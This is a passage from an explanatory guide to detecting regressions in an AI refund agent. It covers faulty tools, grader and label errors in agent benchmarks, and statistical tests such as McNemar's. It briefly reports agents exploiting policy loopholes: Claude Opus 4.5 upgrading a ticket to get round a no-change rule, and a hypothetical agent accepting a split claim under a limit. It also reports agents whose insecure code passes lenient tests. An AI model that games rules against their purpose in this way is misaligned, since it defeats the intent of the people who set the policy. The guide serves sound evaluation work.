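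Some existing benchmarks work roughly like this. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes ToolSandbox, a benchmark of 1,032 scenarios that checks for milestones the agent should reach and events that must not happen. *MANTRA* (2026) generates checks on agents' traces and applies them to six models on 285 tasks. None of the models followed procedures very reliably. Qwen3.6 never changed data too early in the airline and retail tasks, which may be why it did best on them.

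### Tools that return a false value

So far we have assumed that the agent's tools return correct data. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* tested 15 public research APIs and found that 11 returned a believable but false value for at least one plausible mistake in a request. Some ignored a filter whose name was slightly wrong and counted everything, which gave totals up to 691 times too large. Others cut off a long list without any warning. If the shop's claim history were cut off this way, the agent might see only one of three earlier claims and settle a claim that should have gone to a human.

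The researchers then gave agents counting tasks in which a tool repeatedly returned a wrong number. Seven openly available models reported a wrong count in 74.0% of these runs. When the models were told that the number had failed a check, 70.1% of their answers were still wrong. Also allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%, but the rate for individual models ranged from 0% to 59%.

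The researchers' own system, SilentGuard, puts the check in the software around the model and withholds any number that fails it. Suppose the shop's database holds five earlier claims from a customer, one of them from the last three months. The counts of recent and older claims must add up to the total, as they do here (1 + 4 = 5). If the API ignores the date filter, it returns five for both groups. Since 5 + 5 doesn't equal 5, the software can detect the fault without knowing the right answer.

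With SilentGuard, 1.7% of the open models' answers were wrong. Three versions of GPT-5.6 gave wrong answers 70.2% of the time without SilentGuard and 0.5% with it, so the problem isn't limited to weak models.

SilentGuard mostly prevents wrong answers by declining to answer. When a tool was faulty, the share of correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%. SilentGuard also can't detect a fault that leaves the sums consistent. On six new types of fault, 24.5% of answers were still wrong, down from 61.1%. Declining to answer is less of a problem for a refund agent than for a counting agent, because the refund agent can pass the case to a human.

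The shop should therefore add a rule that the agent escalates when it can't establish the facts, and include test cases in which a tool returns a false value. In one, the claim history comes back empty although the order records show three refunds this month. The case includes this contradiction because the agent couldn't fairly be expected to escalate if it had no way to detect the fault. The tool should return the false value on every call, since some real faults persist. When each request was sent twice, 74.4% of the open models' answers were still wrong. A matching case with correct data would show whether the agent escalates everyone.

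### When the tests run

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends testing after any change to the prompt, the tools, the model or the information the agent draws on. Red Hat, in *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026), runs only ordinary software tests on every proposed code change. These replace the model with prepared responses, so they can't test its decisions. In Red Hat's example, an agent passes all of them and then starts searching the web whenever someone says hello. Red Hat runs tests with the live model nightly because they are too slow and expensive to run on every change.

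Results from a small subset of cases can be misleading. Barton's team tried a new way for its agent to reason about tools, and the results on a small subset looked great, but the weekly run of the full set immediately revealed a regression.

A reasonable schedule for the shop would be:

| When | What runs |
|---|---|
| Every code change | Replays of recorded incidents, with no model calls |
| Before releasing a new model, prompt, tool or change to the surrounding software | All 200 cases with the live model |
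| Every night | The regression suite, on the version customers are using |
| Every week | All 200 cases, on the version customers are using |

The nightly and weekly runs are meant to catch unannounced changes. If the shop has changed nothing since the previous run and the agent's results drop by more than chance would explain, the provider has most likely changed the model. The shop can be fairly sure of this because its tests use a restored database and copies of its tools, so little else could have changed.

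For the same reason, these runs can't detect changes in a real tool. If the live order lookup starts returning the dispatch date instead of the delivery date, the copy will still return the delivery date, and every case will pass. The shop can easily catch this by looking up a few known orders in the live system each night and comparing the dates with those on file.

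## Whether the labels and graders are right

All of these tests assume that the label is right. Critics of labelled sets object that a score measures only how closely the agent agrees with whoever wrote the labels. That person may have misread the policy, a colleague may read it differently, and either may later change their mind. A grader can also be wrong when the label is right, for instance if it accepts "$180" but rejects "$180.00". A lower score could therefore mean that the new version is worse, or that it no longer matches mistakes in the labels or the grader.

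### Agreement between labellers

The simplest check is to have two people label the same cases without seeing each other's answers. Suppose Ana and Ben, two members of the shop's support team, label 1,000 ordinary requests using the old policy, which spoke only of "large, repeated or suspicious" claims:

| | Ben: escalate | Ben: do not escalate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: escalate** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
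| **Ana: do not escalate** | 20 | 940 | 960 |
| **Total** | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

They agree on 96% of the requests, but nearly all of that agreement is on easy ones. Of the 60 requests that at least one of them would escalate, they agree on only 20.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

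Ana and Ben each escalate 4% of requests, and they agree on 96% of requests. If they chose at random at that rate, both would escalate 0.16% of requests (0.04 × 0.04) and both would leave 92.16% to the agent (0.96 × 0.96), so chance agreement is 92.32%. Kappa is (0.96 − 0.9232) ÷ (1 − 0.9232), or about 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, two researchers sorted 35 suspected failures into genuine failures, partial failures and false alarms. They agreed on only 28 (80%), but their kappa was 0.63. They used the three categories more evenly than Ana and Ben used their two, so chance agreement was only about 45%.

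People can agree well about agents' actions when the categories are clear. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators judged whether individual steps of computer-using agents served the user's task. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two labellers and corrects for chance, was 0.84. A majority vote settled the remaining disagreements.

Labellers can have a high kappa and still be wrong. If Ana and Ben both think the $200 limit applies to the amount the shop pays, they will agree on the wrong label for the customer who claimed $240 for a lamp and accepted $190.

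### Criteria drift

Shreya Shankar and colleagues documented criteria drift, which Husain also warns about, in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They asked nine practitioners to write automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria as they saw new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them at first rejected any answer containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they decided it was enough if most of the entities were.

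Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but had to discover those criteria by grading. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said one. Another twice gave a bad grade to an output he didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with his earlier grades.

The study was small, and participants had at most 40 minutes with an unfamiliar tool. Their task also depended more on personal taste than applying a refund policy does. But applying the shop's rule about accounts that contradict the order record still requires judgement, so some drift seems likely.

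Drift can be an improvement, as when a reader discovers a kind of failure that the policy doesn't cover. But it can also come from people lowering their standards to suit the model, which may have happened with the proper nouns. Someone who has read a hundred of the old version's traces may have adopted its threshold for escalating, and would then mark a stricter new version as wrong.

Either kind of drift is a problem if the first 50 labels follow one reading of the rule and the next 50 follow another. The shop could have its labellers read 20 or 30 requests before they settle the rule. If they change the rule later, they should check the labels they have already written.

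### Graders that reject good work

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source software. An agent writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. Three experts independently reviewed each problem before the set came out in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one.

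They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems:

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test demands a particular implementation | 35.5% | Test imports a function by a name that the task never mentions |
| Test checks something the task didn't ask for | 18.8% | Task describes one bug, but the tests cover three |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed. But it amounts to 82 problems, so at least 16% of the 500 are faulty.

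A model can pass a faulty test if the answer was in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't mention, and the model's reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's release notes. A team comparing this model with an older one might have recorded the result as better programming.

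OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. After AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the set). Engineers, working five to a task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

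Customer-service tests have similar faults. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-Bench task in which a customer cancels two reservations and asks what her other upcoming flights cost. Those flights cost $402 and $306. The agent correctly told her $708 and made all the right changes to the database, but it failed because the answer key required the figure 1,628, which included the reservations she had asked to cancel.

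A model can fail a task because it followed the instructions. Anthropic reports that METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had several tasks that told agents to reach a stated score but were graded on exceeding it, so models that stopped at the stated score failed.

CORE-Bench asks agents to rerun the code behind scientific papers and answer questions about the results. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, most of Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 42% to 95% on the benchmark came from changing the software around the model, although the result is often cited as an example of bad grading. Switching to Claude Code raised the score to 78% before anyone corrected the grading. The rest of the rise came from accepting eight answers that the grader had wrongly rejected, some over tiny rounding differences, and removing a task whose data was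 no longer online.

The team says that many of these errors were hard to see when the best agents scored about 20%. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose 3 of every 100 labels are wrong, and an agent is equally likely to err on any case. If the agent makes the right decision 70% of the time, wrong labels cause only about one in fifteen of its recorded failures. If it is right 98% of the time, they cause about three in five. A team with a good agent should therefore expect faults in the test to cause many of the agent's remaining recorded failures.

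### Graders that accept bad work

A grader that is too lenient is harder to notice, because few people investigate a pass. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* counts 170 silent failures in 1,030 traces, in which the agents' code passed its tests but was insecure. In one task, a program built a system command from text supplied by a user, which would let an attacker run their own commands. The agent limited the text's length and renamed some variables but left the dangerous command in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless text.

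That is about 17% of the traces. It isn't an estimate of how often agents fail silently, because the researchers chose many of the tasks to explore particular patterns of failure, and every agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Their automatic security checks flagged 252 traces, and a manual review dismissed 82 of them.

The study also shows why agreement between several agents is a poor substitute for a label. Of the 170 failures, 107 came from just 26 tasks on which at least three of the seven agent systems failed in comparable ways. All seven used the same model, so the overlap may partly reflect that model's tendencies. If the shop labelled its cases by majority vote among several agents, it could easily record a shared mistake as the right answer. A model judge can make the same kind of mistake.

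Some of SWE-bench Pro's tests are too lenient, as well as some being too strict. For 9.4% of the tasks, lenient tests were the main fault OpenAI's engineers named most often, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports a check of 100 random tasks done with Claude's help. One task was to let people register without an email address, but both of its tests supply one, so neither checks the new feature. In another task, the tests treat "is not one of" as "is one of", so they pass incorrect code and fail correct code.

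### How a wrong label produces a false regression

Suppose 5 of the shop's 100 labels are wrong. The old version makes the same wrong decision as the label on all five, and the new version gets all five right. On the other 95 cases, the two versions make identical decisions and get 90 right:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a correct label (of 95) | 90 | 90 |
| Matches a wrong label (of 5) | 5 | 0 |
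| Score on the test | 95% | 90% |
| Decisions that are actually right | 90% | 95% |

The test shows five negative flips, but none are real. The new version scores five points lower even though it is five points better.

Random slips in the labels would not do this on average. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong, and the errors have nothing to do with what either version decides, an agent with true accuracy *a* scores

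*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

The first term counts right decisions that match a correct label, and the second counts wrong decisions that match a wrong label. The difference between two versions' scores is (1 − 2*e*) times the real difference. With 5% of labels wrong, a real drop of 20 points appears as a drop of 18.

False regressions come mainly from label errors that match the old version's mistakes. This can easily happen when labellers are shown the old version's decisions and asked whether they look right. They will accept some wrong decisions, and a new version that handles those requests correctly will then be marked wrong. A team can avoid this by having people label each request before they see what any agent did.

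Bad labels have distorted comparisons between real models. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a document describing the model's test results, Anthropic gives scores on τ²-Bench's airline tasks before and after it corrected faults in them:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |

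A team moving from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 would have seen no improvement on the original tasks but a gain of about ten points on the corrected ones. A seven-point gain between Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 on the original tasks disappeared on the corrected ones.

Anthropic was correcting a test of its own models, which calls for some caution, though it sent the corrections to the benchmark's creators. Others have found many faults in these tasks too. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the earlier τ-bench. *SABER* (2025), which re-audited τ-bench, found contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks. It also found retail tasks that tell the agent to use "the credit card" when the customer has several.

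### Keeping labels right

People who favour labelled sets can reply that the labels are at least written down, so anyone can check and correct them, which is much harder to do with a reader's private standard.

Anthropic's rule that two experts should independently reach the same verdict is a good start. For *ATBench* (2026), a set of agent traces labelled as safe or unsafe, two reviewers checked every trace and a third settled disagreements. The reviewers reversed five safe-or-unsafe verdicts that had survived automatic filtering. But SWE-bench Verified still had many faults after three expert reviews per problem. Perhaps some faults become obvious only when a capable agent solves the task in a way that nobody expected.

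Anthropic also recommends writing a reference solution for every case, a known correct result that should pass all the graders. If it fails, the grader or the case is broken. Anthropic says that when a capable model fails a case in every one of many attempts, the case is usually broken. Terminal-Bench (2026), a set of technical tasks for agents, had a task that asked for a PostgreSQL query while its tests accepted only Spark SQL. The benchmark's May 2026 release changed 28 tasks, after which no task in the set remained unsolved.

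A reference solution can't show that a grader is too lenient, so the shop should also write a wrong solution for each case and check that it fails. A reference solution also doesn't prove that the label is right, because the same person may have misread the policy when writing both. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of tests that apply written policies, found the same errors in the reference answers and in the checks meant to verify them.

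The shop should keep disputed cases separate from the rest. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* cites HLE-Verified, which revises a difficult exam for AI models and sorts its questions into verified, revised and uncertain. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* drops the 24 problem tasks and keeps 26. Dropping disputed cases gives a cleaner score, but the shop would do better to keep running them. If the new version decides 15 of 20 disputed cases differently from the old one, its threshold has probably moved, even though nobody can say which decisions were right.

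Each label also needs a version and a reason:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | $180 coffee machine, customer's fourth claim this month |
| Label | Escalate |
| Reason | At least her third claim in three months |
| Labellers | Two, independently, both "escalate" |
| Version | 2 (the policy used to say "repeated claims") |

If the shop later changes the rule to four claims in three months, it can search the reasons to find the labels it needs to review. Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, similarly publishes a dated list of changes with its version of τ²-Bench.

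The shop must score both versions of the agent against the same version of the labels. When it corrects a labelling mistake, it can rescore its saved decisions without running the agent again. When it changes the policy, it also has to change the agent's prompt and rerun the cases.

Finally, someone should read every flip before counting it as a regression. On the shop's 200 cases, the old version fails 12 and the new version fails 32, so there are between 20 and 32 negative flips. At Husain's pace, reading them takes about half an hour. For each one, the reader decides whether the new version, the label or the grader was wrong, or whether the case is unclear.

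But if the shop reads only the new version's failures, every correction will raise the new version's score. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a test for data-engineering agents, examined only tasks that one agent had failed, and acknowledges that other agents' failures might reveal further faults. The shop should also read the positive flips, which may include new mistakes that happen to match a wrong label. It should read a few cases that both versions passed too, because a lenient grader can pass wrong answers from both versions, which produces no flip.

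### When the rule itself is in dispute

Some disagreements remain even after everyone has read the policy carefully. The airline policy in τ²-Bench forbids changes to basic economy tickets, and in some tasks the agent must refuse such a change to pass. The policy also lets passengers upgrade their cabin and allows changes to tickets in the higher cabins. Claude Opus 4.5 failed one of these tasks because it proposed upgrading the customer first and then changing her flight.

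Anthropic's guide to testing agents says the model "actually came up with a better solution for the user", while the company's system card says the model followed the letter of the policy but reached an outcome the policy was meant to prevent. Both descriptions are reasonable, and whether the agent passed depends on whether the airline cares more about the wording or the purpose of its rule. When Anthropic stated in the policy that changes were not allowed by any route, the model stopped using the loophole.

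Changing the labels without changing the policy leaves open how the policy should be read. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines τ³-bench, a later release that revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks. Two of those tasks depend on the same policy clause, but one permits the workaround and the other requires the agent to refuse it. The release settled each task through the simulated customer's instructions and left the policy unchanged, so anyone adding a task has to guess which reading applies.

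The refund agent could find a similar loophole. A customer claims $240 for a lamp, and the agent tells her that it can settle claims of up to $200 immediately. She withdraws her claim and submits another for $195, which the agent pays. The shop's fraud manager might call this a missed escalation, while the head of customer service might call it good service. Adding labellers won't resolve the disagreement, because the two managers want different things. Someone with authority over the policy has to decide and write the decision into the rule.

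In the meantime, the shop can check whether the dispute affects its conclusion. Suppose 6 of its 200 cases are contested, and the new version passes 20 fewer cases than the old one. Reversing a label changes that gap by at most 2, so even if the shop reversed all 6, the new version would still pass at least 8 fewer cases. It is therefore worse on this set however the dispute is settled. If the new version had passed only 4 fewer cases, and all 4 were contested, the shop could not tell from the test which version was better until it decided which decisions it wanted in those cases.

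## How to tell a regression from chance

Even when every label is right, a new version can score lower than the old one by chance. The agent may decide the same case differently on another run, and a different set of 100 cases would give a somewhat different score. The shop has to work out how large a drop must be before chance can't plausibly explain it.

### Two ways to calculate a flip rate

Of the 100 test cases that need a human, the old version of the refund agent misses 10 and the new version misses 30. Suppose that comparing the two versions case by case gives:

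| | New version escalates | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version escalates** | 66 | 24 | 90 |
| **Old version misses** | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

There are 24 negative flips and 4 positive ones. Yan and colleagues divide the negative flips by all the cases, while Sheng and Lu divide them by the cases that the old version got right:

negative flip rate over all cases = 24 ÷ 100 = 24%

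negative flip rate over cases the old version got right = 24 ÷ 90 = 26.7%

The 24% is the share of the shop's difficult work that has newly gone wrong. The 26.7% is the chance that a previously correct decision is now wrong. They are close because the old version was right on most cases, but they can be far apart when the old model is weaker. When Sheng and Lu replaced Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, 365 of the 1,245 questions that the old model had answered correctly flipped to wrong. That is 29.3% of the questions it had answered correctly, but only 12.2% of all 3,000. Anyone comparing flip rates from two studies should check the denominator of each.

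A version that makes more errors can also have more negative flips. Yan and colleagues therefore suggest a relative rate, which divides the flip rate by the rate expected if the two versions' errors were unrelated. For the shop, the expected rate is 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%, so the relative rate is 24 ÷ 27, or 89%, which means the new misses overlap very little with the old ones. When Yan and colleagues trained the same small image network twice, the relative rate was only 30%, because the two copies mostly failed on the same images.

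### McNemar's test

McNemar's exact test uses only the flips, because the 72 cases on which the shop's two versions agree can't show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the 28 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin toss. The test calculates how often 28 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 24 to 4.

There are 2²⁸, or 268,435,456, possible sequences of 28 tosses. Only 24,158 of them contain four heads or fewer, which is about 0.009%. Doubling this to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.0002. With *b* negative flips and *c* positive flips, the general formula is

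p = 2 × [C(*b* + *c*, 0) + C(*b* + *c*, 1) + … + C(*b* + *c*, *m*)] ÷ 2^(*b* + *c*),

where *m* is the smaller of *b* and *c*, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*. If the two counts are equal, p is 1.

Researchers conventionally treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference. The shop's p-value is far below that, so chance is a very poor explanation for the difference. But the p-value is not the probability that the new version is as good as the old one, and it doesn't measure the size of the regression.

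To estimate the size, the shop can put an error bar on the drop. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from a researcher at Anthropic, recommends taking the difference between the two versions on each case and calculating the standard error of those differences. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one sample to another. For the shop it is

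√[(0.24 + 0.04 − 0.20²) ÷ 100] = 4.9 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured drop, so the true drop is probably between 10 and 30 points. If the shop had only the two totals, 90 and 70, the standard error would be 5.5 points. Miller calls this reduction in the standard error "free" because the team only has to run both versions on the same cases. The reduction is larger when the two versions tend to fail on the same cases.

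### Why a small set may prove nothing

Suppose the shop has only 20 cases that need a human. The old version escalates 18 and the new version 14, which is the same fall from 90% to 70%. There are five negative flips and one positive flip. Of the 64 possible sequences of six coin tosses, 14 are at least that uneven, so p is 14 ÷ 64, or 0.22. The new version may have regressed just as much as in the previous example, but this test has too few cases to show it.

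A test's power is its chance of detecting a real regression. If an upgrade changes 24% of difficult cases from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, McNemar's test detects the regression about 20% of the time with 20 cases, 74% with 50 and 97% with 100. A team that tests 20 cases and takes a non-significant result to mean the upgrade is safe will therefore miss a regression of this size about 80% of the time.

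Miller gives a formula for how many cases a team needs. For an 80% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm, it comes to

number of cases = 7.85 × (variance of the difference on each case) ÷ (size of the drop)².

Because the formula squares the drop, halving the drop that a team wants to detect can quadruple the number of cases. If 4% of cases flip positively and the agent runs once on each case, the shop needs roughly:

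| True drop in correct escalations | Negative flips | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 24% | 50 |
| 10 points | 14% | 130 |
| 5 points | 9% | 400 |
| 2 points | 6% | 2,000 |

McNemar's exact test needs slightly more cases than this approximate formula gives. In Miller's example, a test needs 969 questions to detect a difference of three points, so he suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000.

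Few teams will label 2,000 difficult cases. The shop's 100 are enough to detect a drop from 90% to 70%, but they would usually miss a drop from 90% to 85%. The smaller drop would add two missed escalations a day, at a net cost of about $190. The shop can decide whether labelling another 300 difficult cases is worth that much.

### What a perfect score leaves possible

If a later version escalates all 100 difficult cases, its true miss rate could still be above zero. An agent that misses 3% of such cases would escalate all 100 about 5% of the time, since 0.97 to the power of 100 is 0.048.

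According to the rule of three, if a test finds no errors in *n* independent cases, the team can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. The 3 comes from solving (1 − rate)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives a rate of roughly 2.996 ÷ *n*.

| Cases without an error | True rate could still be nearly |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With 40 difficult requests a day, a 3% miss rate would mean slightly more than one missed escalation a day. The rule applies to flips too. If a new version shows no negative flips in 100 cases, up to 3% of similar cases could still flip.

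### Cases that are really one case

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. If a team creates 100 cases by writing 20 claims in five wordings each, and the agent always makes the same decision on all five wordings of a claim, the 100 cases provide only as much information as 20. The 24 negative and 4 positive flips would then be equivalent to about five negative flips and one positive, and p would be about 0.22 instead of 0.0002.

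Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds a term for how strongly results are correlated within each group of related cases. The term is about zero if the results are unrelated, and if they always match, each group counts as a single case. The clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one for DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, and nearly twice the ordinary one for a test that repeats each mathematics problem in ten languages.

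The shop can also resample its results by claim, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrases of a question. The shop draws whole claims at random, keeps all five wordings of each, and recalculates the drop, repeating this thousands of times to see how much the drop varies. The paper cites Messing's (2026) finding that standard errors from typical language-model tests are 40–60% too small.

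Teams can use an existing Python library for paired and clustered comparisons. *evalci* (2026) describes the library and notes that every routine in it is decades old.

### False alarms from checking many slices

The shop also looks at each reason for escalating separately. The drop in each slice could consist of these flips:

| Slice | Negative flips | Positive flips | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim above $200 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
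| Third or later claim in three months | 19 | 0 | 0.000004 |
| Account contradicts the order record | 4 | 2 | 0.69 |

Here the result is clear, but checking more slices makes a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, three independent checks have a 14% chance of producing at least one, and twenty have a 64% chance. A developer who checks twenty slices of an unchanged agent will probably find one that seems to have got worse.

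The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of checks. With 20 slices, the shop would investigate only p-values below 0.0025. The correction makes real regressions harder to detect. Even when all the flips are negative, a slice needs at least 6 of them for a p-value below 0.05 and at least 10 for one below 0.0025, so a slice of five cases can't reach either threshold. The shop should therefore choose a few important slices in advance, and treat a surprising result in any other slice as a reason to collect new cases of that kind.

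Comparing several new versions at once also makes false alarms more likely. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired comparison to any number of models by first testing whether there is any difference among them. False alarms also accumulate when a test is repeated. A nightly test with a 5% false alarm rate would wrongly report a regression about 18 times a year.

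### When a version disagrees with itself

Suppose the old version has a 90% chance of being right on each difficult case, and the shop runs it twice on 100 such cases. The chance that it is right the first time and wrong the second is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, and the reverse is equally likely. The shop would see about nine negative flips and nine positive ones, even though it compared the version with itself.

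The score alone doesn't show how often this will happen. An agent that is always right on 90 of the cases and always wrong on the other 10 would also score 90%, but would have no flips between runs. The shop can find out which kind of agent it has by running the old version twice before testing the new one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* similarly checks its method by comparing two samples from a single model, since any difference between them must be due to chance.

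McNemar's test allows for some of this random variation, which produces about as many positive flips as negative ones. But it can't detect a change that breaks as many cases as it fixes. With 24 flips each way, p would be 1. But if two runs of the old version normally differ by 9 flips each way, 24 each way suggests that the new version has changed many decisions. Someone should read those cases even though the score is the same.

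Variation also matters to customers. The measure pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts at a case. An agent that is right 90% of the time makes five correct decisions in a row 59% of the time, since 0.9⁵ is 0.59. The measure pass@k is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, which is almost 100% for the same agent over five attempts. Anthropic recommends pass^k for agents that deal with customers, who expect consistent behaviour, and pass@k for tools where one good result is enough. For refunds, pass@k is nearly useless, because the shop can't take back a wrong payment by running the agent again.

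A team can estimate pass^k from repeated runs. If an agent gets a case right in 9 runs out of 10, half of the possible groups of five runs include the failure, so the estimate of pass^5 is 50%. The team then averages the estimates over all its cases.

Random variation makes it impractical to block a release after a single failure. If a regression suite has 150 cases and the agent is right 99% of the time on each, all 150 will pass in only 22% of runs. A better rule is to rerun a failed case several times and investigate if it keeps failing.

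### How much agents vary in practice

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's score varies between repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. They combined three models with two harnesses and two randomness settings, and ran each combination ten times, making 60,000 attempts in total. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If each version is run only once, an improvement of two or three points could therefore easily be luck.

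Scores still varied when the temperature, the setting that controls a model's randomness, was zero and the model always chose the most likely next word. Small differences in how computers carry out the calculations changed the results, and one agent's scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Two runs of the same agent often differed within the first few per cent of their text, and these early differences led to different solutions. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to steady the scores, because this changes the behaviour the team is trying to measure.

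One of the agents solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have solved 0.5% of them five times in a row. So the agent was more reliable on some problems than others, and a team can't calculate pass^k from the average score alone.

Results on a single task can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks. On one task in that group it led by 0.300, and nobody had repeated the runs to see whether that lead would last.

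Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, then scored each result on a million flights that no agent had seen. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on this one task. Scores typically varied more between runs of the same pairing than average scores varied between pairings. When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one scored higher 28–44% of the time. They estimated that telling the agents apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each.

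A larger model was clearly better over all the runs, by about seven standard errors, but a comparison of one run each still favoured the smaller model 28% of the time. One run can therefore give the wrong answer even when the improvement is real. These results come from a single task with a continuous score, so the numbers of runs don't carry over directly to yes-or-no decisions.

### More runs or more cases

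Running each case several times and averaging the results reduces the variation between runs, but not the variation that comes from which cases are in the set. In an example from Miller, the chance of passing is spread evenly across the cases from 0 to 100%. Compared with one run per case, two runs cut the variance of the score by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

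Repeated runs can still make a small test set substantially more sensitive. Miller also considers a test with 198 questions, about the size of the shop's full set. Under his assumptions, running each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. According to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that their 500-problem test needs about 9 runs to detect an improvement of two points and about 36 to detect an improvement of one.

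For the shop, new cases are usually more useful than extra runs because they may also reveal new kinds of failure. But someone has to label each new case, whereas another run only takes computing time.

### Has this particular case changed?

Repeated runs also help a team decide whether a flip on one case is real. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, adapts the Reliable Change Index, which psychologists use to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. He gave 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro to two pairs of small models, ten times each, and calculated for every question

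index = (new share correct − old share correct) ÷ standard error of the difference.

The standard error depends on how consistent the models are, which he estimated by repeatedly splitting the ten runs in half and comparing the halves. An index above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change. For the upgrade from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the standard error was 0.085, so a question that went from nine correct answers out of ten to five would have an index of −0.4 ÷ 0.085, or −4.7.

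Llama's overall score rose by 1.6 points. By this measure, the new version improved on 11.0% of the questions, got worse on 10.3% and showed no reliable change on the rest. It did worse in physics and better in law, psychology and economics. Qwen3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen2.5 but did worse in law.

Cacioli also compared the Llama models using a single answer to each question at temperature zero. This missed 42% of the changes that the index counted as reliable. Of the 329 changes it flagged, 83 (25%) weren't reliable. In his summary, he describes these as 25% of the unchanged questions, but they are about 5% of those.

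The index probably finds too many changes, because it applies the same standard error to every question. Answers vary most on questions that a model gets right about half the time. Two identical versions would differ by two or more correct answers out of ten on about half of these questions, and all of those differences would count as reliable on the Llama index. But many of the changes were too large to be explained by this variation. Among the Qwen questions that changed, the median shift was nine answers out of ten.

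Cacioli's check against chance doesn't settle whether the changes between versions were real. He shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and counted how many questions seemed to get worse each time. For Qwen, the real count was 254, below the cutoff of 299 for the top 5% of shuffled results. But 299 is about what shuffling would give if it only reversed the direction of the 560 changes at random. In that case, the check shows only that declines weren't unusually common among the changes.

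For a single case, the shop could instead use Fisher's exact test, which compares the two counts. With ten runs of each version, the number of correct decisions must fall from 10 to 5, or from 9 to 3, for p to be below 0.05. Ten runs can therefore confirm that a case has clearly broken but will often miss a smaller change.

The shop should also rerun both versions when it investigates a flip. It chose the case because the old version succeeded and the new one failed, so luck probably contributed to both results. If it reruns only the new version, some failures will turn into passes and the new version will look better than it is.

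### What studies of model updates found

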